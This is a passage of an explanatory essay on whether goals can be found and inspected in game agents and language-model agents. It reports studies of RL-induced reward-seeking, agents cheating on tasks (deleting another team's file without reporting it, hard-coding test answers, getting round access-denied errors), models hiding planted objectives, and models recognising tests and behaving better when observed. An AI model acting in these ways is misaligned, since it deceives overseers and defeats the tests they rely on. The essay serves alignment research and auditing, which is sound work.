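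All of these tests involved coding, where reinforcement learning is heavy and there are many clues about what a grader checks. In some environments, the models also failed to recall the invented facts, which could hide reward-seeking. The researchers matched the length and variety of the documents for each authority, but they can't rule out that something in the documents made the grader more persuasive. Such a difference wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew during training, since every checkpoint received the same kinds of documents.

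A bigger concern is that the o3 results come from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. One possible reason is that Olmo had less reinforcement learning than o3, but the two models differ in many other ways. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

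### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Several groups have tried to work out when it should. A useful starting point is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

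where *z* is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is how strongly training favours that attempt, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when *w* and *z* tend to be high together.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 70% of the time and the others succeed 50% of the time, so the overall success rate is 52%. If training made the model imitate its successful attempts, the share that reason about the grader would rise from 10% to 7/52, or about 13.5%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance (0.018) divided by the overall success rate (0.52) is about 0.035. The reasoning would spread even if it didn't cause the success, just as a habit of writing long comments would spread if it happened to accompany good code. In the language models that Soubki and colleagues trained, estimates from the equation closely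 tracked the actual changes in traits.

*Physics of RL* studies what happens when a language model trains on many kinds of task at once. In its toy model, each attempt uses either reward-seeking reasoning or skills specific to the task. Whichever approach succeeds more often becomes more common, and an approach improves faster the more the language model uses it.

Training on more kinds of task gives a model more total practice at reasoning about the grader, if that practice carries over between tasks. For example, a model might make 1,000 attempts at each of 100 kinds of task and reason about the grader in 1% of them. Each task-specific skill would get 990 attempts' worth of practice. Reasoning about the grader would get 10 attempts per task, or 1,000 in total if the practice carries over fully. With 10 kinds of task, the total would be 100.

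In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore start out rare and still win if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more kinds of task the training must include, and the relation is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. This holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task through reward-seeking doesn't improve the direct skill for it, or vice versa, which it says is probably unrealistic.

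One commenter on the essay doubts that reward-seeking would help a model if it depended on skill at each task anyway. Knowing that a grader runs unit tests doesn't tell a model how to write a program that passes them. Another points out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks without being reward-seeking. The same could be true of working out what the user wants. If the grader always rewarded what users wanted, this would succeed just as often as working out what the grader rewards, and a variety of tasks alone wouldn't favour either. Working out what the grader rewards has an advantage when graders make mistakes that a model can predict.

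### What the starting model contributes

If two habits earn the same reward, the outcome may depend on which was more common before reinforcement learning began. Geodesic, a research group, studied this in a simple model where training changes the score of each strategy *i* in proportion to

*p*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − average *r*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of using strategy *i* and *r*ᵢ is its reward. The model turns the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum.

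Suppose a model tries to help the user 20% of the time, tries to please the grader 10% of the time, and fails the other 70%. Either strategy earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3. The logit for helping the user rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the logit for pleasing the grader rises by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After one step of this size, the ratio of helping the user to pleasing the grader rises from 2 to about 2.15, and it keeps growing as training continues. If the starting probabilities were swapped, pleasing the grader would pull ahead instead.

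Someone watching the training scores couldn't tell these two runs apart, because both models improve at the same rate. The difference would show only in situations where the two strategies lead to different actions.

Starting out mostly honest offers less protection when cheating earns more reward. In another version, honest attempts earned 0.8 on average, because the model couldn't solve every task, while cheating always earned 1. A model that started out rarely cheating learned to solve tasks honestly, but switched to cheating after enough further training. When Geodesic simulated training on small random samples of attempts, as real training does, a few early cheats could be enough to turn a run toward cheating. Geodesic presents all this as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way.

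Researchers have begun to measure these pressures in real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. It predicts that spreading a fixed amount of training over more varied tasks favours strategies that work in all of them, such as reward-seeking. This prediction agrees with the toy model. It presents a difficulty for developers, who have good reasons to make training varied. Variety was also the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization in game agents.

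### How often do current agents cheat?

The security company Gray Swan runs new models through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and Faisal gives a fuller ranking.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
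| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it crosses a boundary it should have respected, whether or not it was thinking about a score, so the table is not a ranking of reward-seeking. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That could be carelessness. A coding agent might also learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and use it without any idea of a grader.

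Agents may also cheat because others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, could see their teammates' work. Most of them copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had no reason to do that, so much of the copying looks more like a text predictor's tendency to continue a pattern. The label still had some effect, since nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted".

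A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model isn't reward-seeking. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked fairly trustworthy in a test of honesty alone.

Something similar may be happening in newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have been seeking reward and guessed what the benchmark scored, or it may have taken the line as a hint that shortcuts weren't welcome. peralice calls the result very tentative, and separating the two explanations would take an experiment like the one on o3.

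### MuZero maximises reward without a grader in mind

Turner's argument is much weaker when applied to MuZero. MuZero's programmers built its search to favour high predicted reward, so we know without an experiment that it does.

MuZero isn't reward-seeking in the sense that Højmark and colleagues use. Its reward head predicts a number for an imagined action, and nothing in its design represents a program or person that assigns the number. One commenter on *Physics of RL* distinguishes whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the process that produces its reward as part of the world. MuZero plans ahead but normally treats its reward as a fixed fact about the game. A language model could take account of its grader in every answer while hardly planning at all.

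This affects how each system responds to information about its reward. Text can't change MuZero's objective, but the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour after training on descriptions of a grader that didn't exist. Its belief about the grader served as at least part of a run-time objective. The belief also passes the editing test, since reversing it reversed what the model usually did, and the second honesty experiment had modest success at transfer. But the researchers instilled the belief by retraining all the weights of each checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show where in the network the belief is stored.

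## Can goals and values be read inside a language-model agent?

Some researchers have searched for goals inside language-model agents, using the same kinds of probes and edits that worked on Leela and the Sokoban agents. They have found rough maps, estimates of which action is better, and directions that correspond to character traits. Each could look like a goal, but the edits give reasons to be careful about calling it one.

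### A map, a target and a faint plan

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained a text drawing of the maze, with A for the agent and G for the goal, and an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible.

The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. They then trained a probe to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 mazes. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got 39.1% on those mazes. The probe usually labelled the true goal square correctly, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal and often missed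 walls. Even on 15-by-15 mazes, its best single guess for the goal's position was less than two squares off on average.

After the model had reasoned, just before it gave its move, the accuracy of the map had fallen from 75% to 60%, but the next move had become easier to read. A second probe, which predicted up to ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. An increase is to be expected, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, but even from these the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The reasoning seems to turn a rough picture of the maze into a decision about the next step. Any longer plan shows up much more weakly in the activations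 than it does in the Sokoban agents.

On the recovered maps, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best available. When the model made a mistake in the real maze, its move was right for the recovered map 57.9% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that many mistakes come from a poor picture of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal. That may be so, but two of the four moves are often equally good in an open maze, so some mistakes would match even an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fit the real maze slightly better than the recovered one, at about 87%.

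Arghal and colleagues then copied activations between pairs of mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. Copying at any one of the three layers they tried never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at every layer at once did change it, at least when they copied the activations for the tokens that spelled out the maze. But replacing everything the network has computed about a maze is much like putting another maze in the prompt. In the network with the cheese channels, editing a single activation was often enough to change the agent's move.

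Even a successful edit would only have moved the target. The model heads for G because the prompt tells it to and because its weights make it follow such instructions, and the probe measured neither of these. The probe's only categories were "agent", "goal", "wall" and "open", with none for keys, so it can't explain why 75% of the model's wrong moves in mazes with a useless key went towards the key.

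### Choosing the worse action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Aghzal and colleagues looked for something closer to a value. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on two tasks. One was a 5-by-5 maze in which the agent could see only the four squares next to it, although the prompt kept a record of every square seen so far. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches and clicks until it buys something, then gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the product matches its instructions.

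The agents often played badly. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal in only 12.6% of mazes, and in 81.2% of its runs it ended up looping between the same two moves. The researchers wanted to know whether such an agent had failed to work out which move was better, or had worked it out but not acted on it.

To train a probe for value, they first had to decide what the value of an action was. In the maze, they used

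*V*(*s*, *a*) = −(number of steps still needed to reach the goal after action *a*)

and treated unseen squares as free. If moving up leaves three steps and moving right leaves five, the values are −3 and −5, so up is better. In the shop, they had the model continue 40 times after clicking on each product, and took the average final score as the value of that click.

A linear probe could then rank the actions well. In the maze, it put the best move first in at least about 98% of states, including states where an obstacle forced a detour. In the shop, it picked the better of two products about 80% of the time. The researchers compared the probe's ranking with what the agents did in the same states.

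| Share of states | Maze | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right, agent wrong | 34.2% to 58.3% | 39.8% to 43.9% |
| Agent right, probe wrong | 0.1% to 1.8% | 8.3% to 12.7% |

The gap between the two rows is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the maze probe on the correct answers for 1,200 mazes, and a probe that is almost never wrong will necessarily have a small number in the second row. The first row is more interesting. A linear probe could hardly work out a detour from a list of obstacles, so the network had probably done most of that calculation already, yet the agent still chose a worse move.

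### Why a readable value is not yet a goal

Multiplying the maze probe's output by −1 gives the number of steps left after each move, which is also the value function of an agent whose goal is to stay as far from G as possible. The activations are equally consistent with seeking G and avoiding it, so they show that the network represents distances, but not that it prefers short ones. MuZero does not have this ambiguity, because its search always favours higher predicted value.

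Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may use a different measure of value, so they compared only the rankings of actions, assuming that a better action gets a higher value on any sensible measure. But agents with different preferences can also rank actions differently. An agent that preferred squares it had already seen to unknown ones would sometimes take a longer route, and the researchers would count that as an error even if the route was best by the agent's own measure.

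A formula that Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use to motivate their own work shows what agreement would look like. For an ideal policy that trades off reward against randomness,

log π(*a*) − log π(*b*) = [*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*)] / τ

where *Q* is the value of an action and τ sets the amount of randomness. Under this rule the most probable action is always the most valuable one. The agents in the maze broke it in at least a third of states, so either they were bad at pursuing the value that the researchers had defined or they were pursuing something else. The probe can't distinguish between these.

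Xu and colleagues looked for a different form of value, the chance that a model will answer a question correctly. They found that a probe could predict this using fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, which they call value neurons. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single early layer of a Qwen model cut its score on a maths test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on which layer they chose. Zeroing a random 1% had almost no effect. Zeroing the top 1% barely affected recall of facts in the one layer where they tested it.

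These neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but predicting success is different from preferring it. The edit also only impaired performance, as scrambling a chess program's table of piece values would. The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because some of the neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

### Editing a value

Luo and colleagues first tested whether the agents used the values by pushing the activations along the probe's direction, far enough to change the value the probe read. This had little effect on the agents' choices.

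That doesn't necessarily mean the agents ignored the values, because the best direction for reading something is often a poor direction for changing it. A cook can measure flour by weighing it in a bowl and subtracting the bowl's weight, but using a lighter bowl doesn't add flour. Similarly, a probe gets its best reading by subtracting other things that make the activations vary, so part of any push along its direction changes those other things.

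Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with a family of directions:

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, Σ measures how much the activations vary for other reasons, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for this other variation, and a very large λ leaves just Δμ. The directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

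Luo and colleagues therefore learned a second direction from changes that occur naturally. In the maze, the method works as follows.

1. Take two prompts that differ only in whether one square is free or blocked.
2. Record the change in the values that the probe reads, Δ*v*, and the change in the activations, Δ*h*.
3. Over many such pairs, fit a matrix *B* so that *B*Δ*v* is as close as possible to Δ*h*.
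4. To make one action look better than another, choose the desired Δ*v* and add *B*Δ*v* to the activations.

In the shop, they compared two products on the same page instead of two prompts. These edits shifted the agents' choices more consistently than the probe's direction did, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not have the same effect, nor did edits from a version of the method with the learned relationship scrambled.

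Finally, they let the probe pick the better action at each step and used the learned edit to push the agent towards it.

| Model | Mazes solved | Average score in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The agents' improvement doesn't show that the edits helped them act on values they were already trying to follow. The researchers had trained the probe to recognise good actions, so connecting it to the agent added an outside objective at run time. In the mazes, they also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the probe's best valid move, which may account for part of the gain. They only pushed the agents towards actions the probe favoured. A better test of whether these activations hold something like a goal would be to push the agent to avoid G and see whether it did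 so competently.

### How far the comparison with Leela goes

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the value head nearly always rated the winning move above the one the policy head chose. The language-model agents show a similar split between what the network can evaluate and what it does. In both cases, editing the activations led to better choices without further training. KataGo's losses were different because the evaluation itself was mistaken.

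Leela's developers trained its value head on the results of games, and the full engine uses that head in its search whenever it plays. A mismatch between the value head and the policy head is therefore a mismatch between two working parts of one system. Qwen and GPT-OSS have no value head. The researchers trained the probe afterwards, and deleting it would not change the agent's behavior, so the mismatch here is between the agent and an external measuring tool.

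Leela's engine finds the winning move when it searches more. A language model's closest equivalent to search is its written reasoning, but GPT-OSS-20B, which reasoned briefly before each move, still chose a worse move than the probe did in 37.5% of maze states. The percentages from the two studies aren't comparable, because the researchers studying Leela chose positions where the network failed. They also traced many of those failures to a general bias toward caution in the later layers, and nobody has found a corresponding cause in the language models.

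### Values taken from the model's own choices

One way to define what a model values is by the choices it makes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had each of two models choose between two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story. They fitted a score for each task to these choices, much as developers fit a reward model to people's choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations.

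On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, and 0.94 for the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The predictions were still fairly accurate on topics the researchers had left out of the probe's training. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they swapped the signs. A random direction had no effect.

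The direction seems to reflect a judgement of the task and not just its topic. By default, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the order reversed. On the same conversations, the order did not reverse for a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes the content of text. The probe trained on Gemma's default choices could also steer the choices of six other characters, raising how often they picked a given task from about 5% to 95% on average.

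This is better evidence that a language model uses a value than anything from the maze or the shop. But the edit changes how good one option looks, and whatever makes harmless tasks look good to the Assistant and bad to the evil character is somewhere else. Picking a task directly also requires no knowledge of what leads to what, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can combine goals and knowledge flexibly, as the rats did.

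On the shoggoth view, one hidden agent plays all the characters, so its preferences might show up in all of them. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of that, which counts slightly against the view. Their results don't extend to every model, since the methods they tried produced no comparable steering effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe trained on that model's normal choices also gave almost no information about the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, so a representation of preferences shared across characters may not survive changes to the weights.

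### Directions for character traits

If a character's traits determine what it prefers, researchers could look for those traits. In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this purpose. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The model produces answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups. A developer can measure how strongly a model's activations point in that direction, or add or subtract the vector to change the model's behaviour.

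Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested whether such vectors change decisions as well as words. They built a vector for altruism in a small Qwen model and had the model play simple economic games. In one game, the model received $100 and chose how much to give away. It gave $15 on average without the vector, and up to $55 when they added it. Subtracting the vector had weaker effects. Subtracting a lot of it made the model more generous again, so selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the network.

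Steering with a vector for forgiveness made the model's answers more forgiving, as judged by another model, but made its choices less forgiving in several games. In a game about trusting a partner who had broken that trust before, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and then sent only a small sum. The vector changed how the character talked more reliably than how it acted, and a developer who checked only the text would have missed the less forgiving choices.

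The toxic persona feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o, also in 2025, could serve as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data. The model began to give malicious answers only when bad data reached 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks without becoming openly malicious. In all these cases, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

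No single feature is responsible for the bad character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that had weakened during the harmful training and found several that made the model behave well again when strengthened. In the four open models that Vetter and colleagues studied, strengthening one feature could produce malicious answers up to 62% of the time, more than harmful training did, and in some misaligned models weakening one feature cut the rate to about 1%. But only a fifth of the features they selected as likely causes produced malicious answers at all, and the ones that training had changed most were no better at controlling behaviour than the rest. Features that could make a good model malicious also didn't always correct a misaligned one.

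Steering can also have side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that subtracting persona vectors usually suppressed the unwanted trait and kept answers coherent. But in one Llama model, coherence fell to 40%, and the vectors seemed to overlap with whatever makes models refuse requests. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) suggests using persona vectors to study what training has encouraged or resisted, rather than to adjust a model's traits.

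*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents such a map for three open models. The researchers recorded each model's activations while it played up to 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. The researchers defined an axis, *v*, as the mean activation for the Assistant minus the mean for the other roles. Gemma had nearly the same main differences between roles before fine-tuning. Shifting pretrained models' activations along the axis made the models describe themselves more like consultants and therapists, so fine-tuning seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful characters learned in pretraining.

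The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away in conversations about a user's emotional problems or about the nature of AI. To limit this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for how far the activations *h* must point towards the Assistant:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

The edit changes *h* only when *h* · *v* is below τ, adding just enough of *v* to bring it up to τ. When users tried to get harmful answers by assigning the model a role, the edit cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% in two models, without lowering overall performance on tests of ability.

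The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which character it has moved towards. The angel and demon characters were at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

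## What can an overseer inspect or change in each kind of system?

An overseer might be a developer, an outside auditor or a company that runs the finished system. What they can inspect or change depends on when they step in. Before training they can choose what to reward, but once the system is in use they may only be able to edit a prompt and read a log. The easiest part to edit may not be worth changing, because the system may hardly use it.

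| Where a goal can sit | Who can change it | Cost | How to check the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The developer | Minutes to rewrite, but a trained MuZero needs retraining before it has any effect | Score known outcomes, then test the retrained agent |
| Reward head (MuZero) | Anyone with the weights | Some training on relabelled games | Compare predicted rewards with real ones |
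| Value head (AlphaZero, MuZero) | Anyone with the weights | Usually retraining | Play on from chosen positions and compare the results with the predictions |
| Policy weights (both kinds of system) | Anyone with the weights | From a short fine-tuning run to full training | Test new situations, including ones unrelated to the change |
| Prompt (language models) | The developer and the user, and sometimes outsiders whose text the agent reads | Almost nothing | Read it, then test the agent at the start and in the middle of a task |
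| Written reasoning (language models) | The model writes it, and whoever runs the model may be able to edit it | Little, but the edit lasts for one run | Edit it and see whether the action changes |

### Specifying the goal

A reward function for chess fits on one line and gives every finished game an exact score. A program can apply it to a million games overnight without anyone having to interpret it. But an exact reward function may still leave out something important, as the Crafter agent's did when it led the agent into lava.

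Developers of language models describe the behavior they want in long prose documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Prose can cover matters that are hard to score with a formula, such as how to treat a user who seems to be a teenager, but someone has to interpret it in each case. The document also affects the model's weights only indirectly, through training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes teaching the model the spec through many varied examples. The model can learn something slightly different from what the document's writers meant, much as MuZero can learn a stand-in for its reward.

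Checking whether a model follows such a document is harder than counting wins. *Constitutional Adherence*, an online digest of one of Anthropic's reports, describes an AI investigator that focuses on 40 areas where the constitution differs from what any well-behaved model would do. The investigator builds scenarios around those differences, and each conversation gets a score from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Focusing on the differences is sensible, as moving the coin in CoinRun was, because a model that had learned only generic good behaviour could pass an ordinary test. However, an average score near 0 is hard to interpret, because a 0 can mean either that the conversation never touched on a dimension or that the model handled it competently.

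Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on following the constitution and that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and they provide better evidence of progress between models than of how often a model departs from the constitution in real use.

OpenAI tested obedience to narrower rules in simulated office work full of deliberate traps. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases 18.8% of the time. When the prompt included a written policy on when to ask the user first, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra, which had been trained to act carefully and follow such policies, caused these outcomes 3.4% of the time without the policy and 3.0% with it. Much of Sol's caution depended on the prompt, but most of Astra's seems to have been in its weights already. In another test, Astra still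 tried to get round warnings such as an "access denied" error in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

### Following the training

While MuZero trains, its developer can check each head separately, because the game provides the right answers. A low loss only shows that the heads are accurate in situations like those in training, so the developer also needs levels where the intended goal would lead to different actions than the goals MuZero is likely to learn in its place.

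A language model's aims can't be checked against a known answer or inferred from its training scores. Developers can compare checkpoints, as researchers did when they gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about its grader. OpenAI also had another model search Astra's reasoning during training for remarks about grading or monitoring, a method that counts only what Astra writes down. These remarks became slightly more common as training went on, though the increase varied between datasets.

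Changing the training data also carries different risks in the two kinds of system. If Marks and colleagues are right that fine-tuning adjusts a whole character, correcting the way a language model writes code might alter how it gives medical advice. Its developer therefore has to test behaviour unrelated to the examples they changed, while MuZero's developer can mostly confine the tests to one game.

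### Auditing for a hidden objective

Before releasing a language model, developers want to know whether it has an aim that nobody intended. Audits for such aims are hard to evaluate when nobody knows the right answer, so researchers have planted hidden aims in models and asked others to find them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use in fine-tuning, and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

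In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from an open Llama model in three stages.

1. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for film recommendations at the end of an answer.
2. They used preference training to make it exploit most of these biases, leaving five out.
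3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing, even under determined questioning.

The model also exploited the five biases it had read about but never practised exploiting. One would expect this transfer from a goal combined with knowledge, and a list of memorised tricks wouldn't produce it.

After the third stage, the model almost never confessed when questioned. The original researchers had some success with indirect methods, such as having the model continue a third-person description of an assistant, which revealed the biases in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, these methods failed as well. But one feature in the network's activations was active when the model exploited any of several quite different biases, and also when it processed the invented documents. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who didn't know the secret might have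 ignored it, though the researchers didn't run a game to test this.

AI auditors can repeat such a game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes one that solved the original game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools read the network's internals and searched its training data. The researchers had used this game to develop the auditor, so the success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

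*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

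Tools that read or edit activations did less well. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against confessing. With models more resistant to confessing, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points on average. Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but missed its meaning. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A tool found features related to the format of such problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

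Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the auditor found it in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real model with an unwanted aim would resemble. Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, which would make all of these models easier to audit than a real one.

Two later methods did better on narrower problems. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave a Mistral model and a Qwen model hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert. It compared each model's activations with those of reference models and found features that were roughly 5 to 22 times as active when the model expressed its objective. Suppressing these features cut expression of the objective from 100% to 0%, but suppressing them only while the model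 read the prompt had no effect. The planted objectives therefore passed both the reading and editing tests, though the method had the advantage of reference models that lacked those objectives. An objective that every model shared would be harder to find this way.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it used. The researchers chose these from 13 because they showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. This is a fair way to test the method, but a real hidden aim might affect behaviour much less often.

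Anthropic has also tested an audit similar to the one it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's own summary and scores revealed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations, many with milder misbehaviour, obscured that evidence. The researcher found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

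The saboteur models were not trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues did not study models that behave well because they recognise an audit, and left that for later work.

### When a model recognises a test

A behavioural test is useful if a system acts in the test as it would in real use. Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a failure. If the tests represent real use, its true failure rate is probably below about 1%. But suppose it recognised 270 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use. Then only the other 30 are evidence of its true failure rate, and the overseer usually doesn't know which 30 they were. Thirty passes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

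Developers have already lost some evidence because models recognise tests. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail and attempted murder. Its responses often described the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic suspected that the model recognised them even when its responses didn't mention it. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests and reasoned about being graded, sometimes without putting this into words.

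Apollo Research tested Astra in six simulated environments at two reasoning settings. At the lower setting, Astra remarked on being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the higher setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that attacks only fake targets is less worrying than one that attacks anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises, and that it often noted in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation. The institute didn't treat these remarks as an excuse, because models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them.

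A Go program is unlikely to behave differently when it is being tested. Its network receives a board position, which doesn't indicate who is watching, and nothing in training made the result depend on that. A tester can copy a position from a real game exactly and see what the program does. The difficulty is choosing the right positions, as KataGo's losses to strange ring formations showed.

In principle, an overseer could avoid the problem with a language model too, by copying real situations exactly. OpenAI tried something close to this with 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation unchanged, had Astra write the next turn, and used another model to imitate the computer's responses. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. A model asked to pick the genuine run from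 each pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%.

In this simulation, Astra took 53% fewer seriously unwanted actions than Sol. The difference was about 57% after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, so stated recognition of a test doesn't explain it, though unstated recognition might. A separate problem is that OpenAI identified unwanted actions by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's.

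### Replaying a search tree

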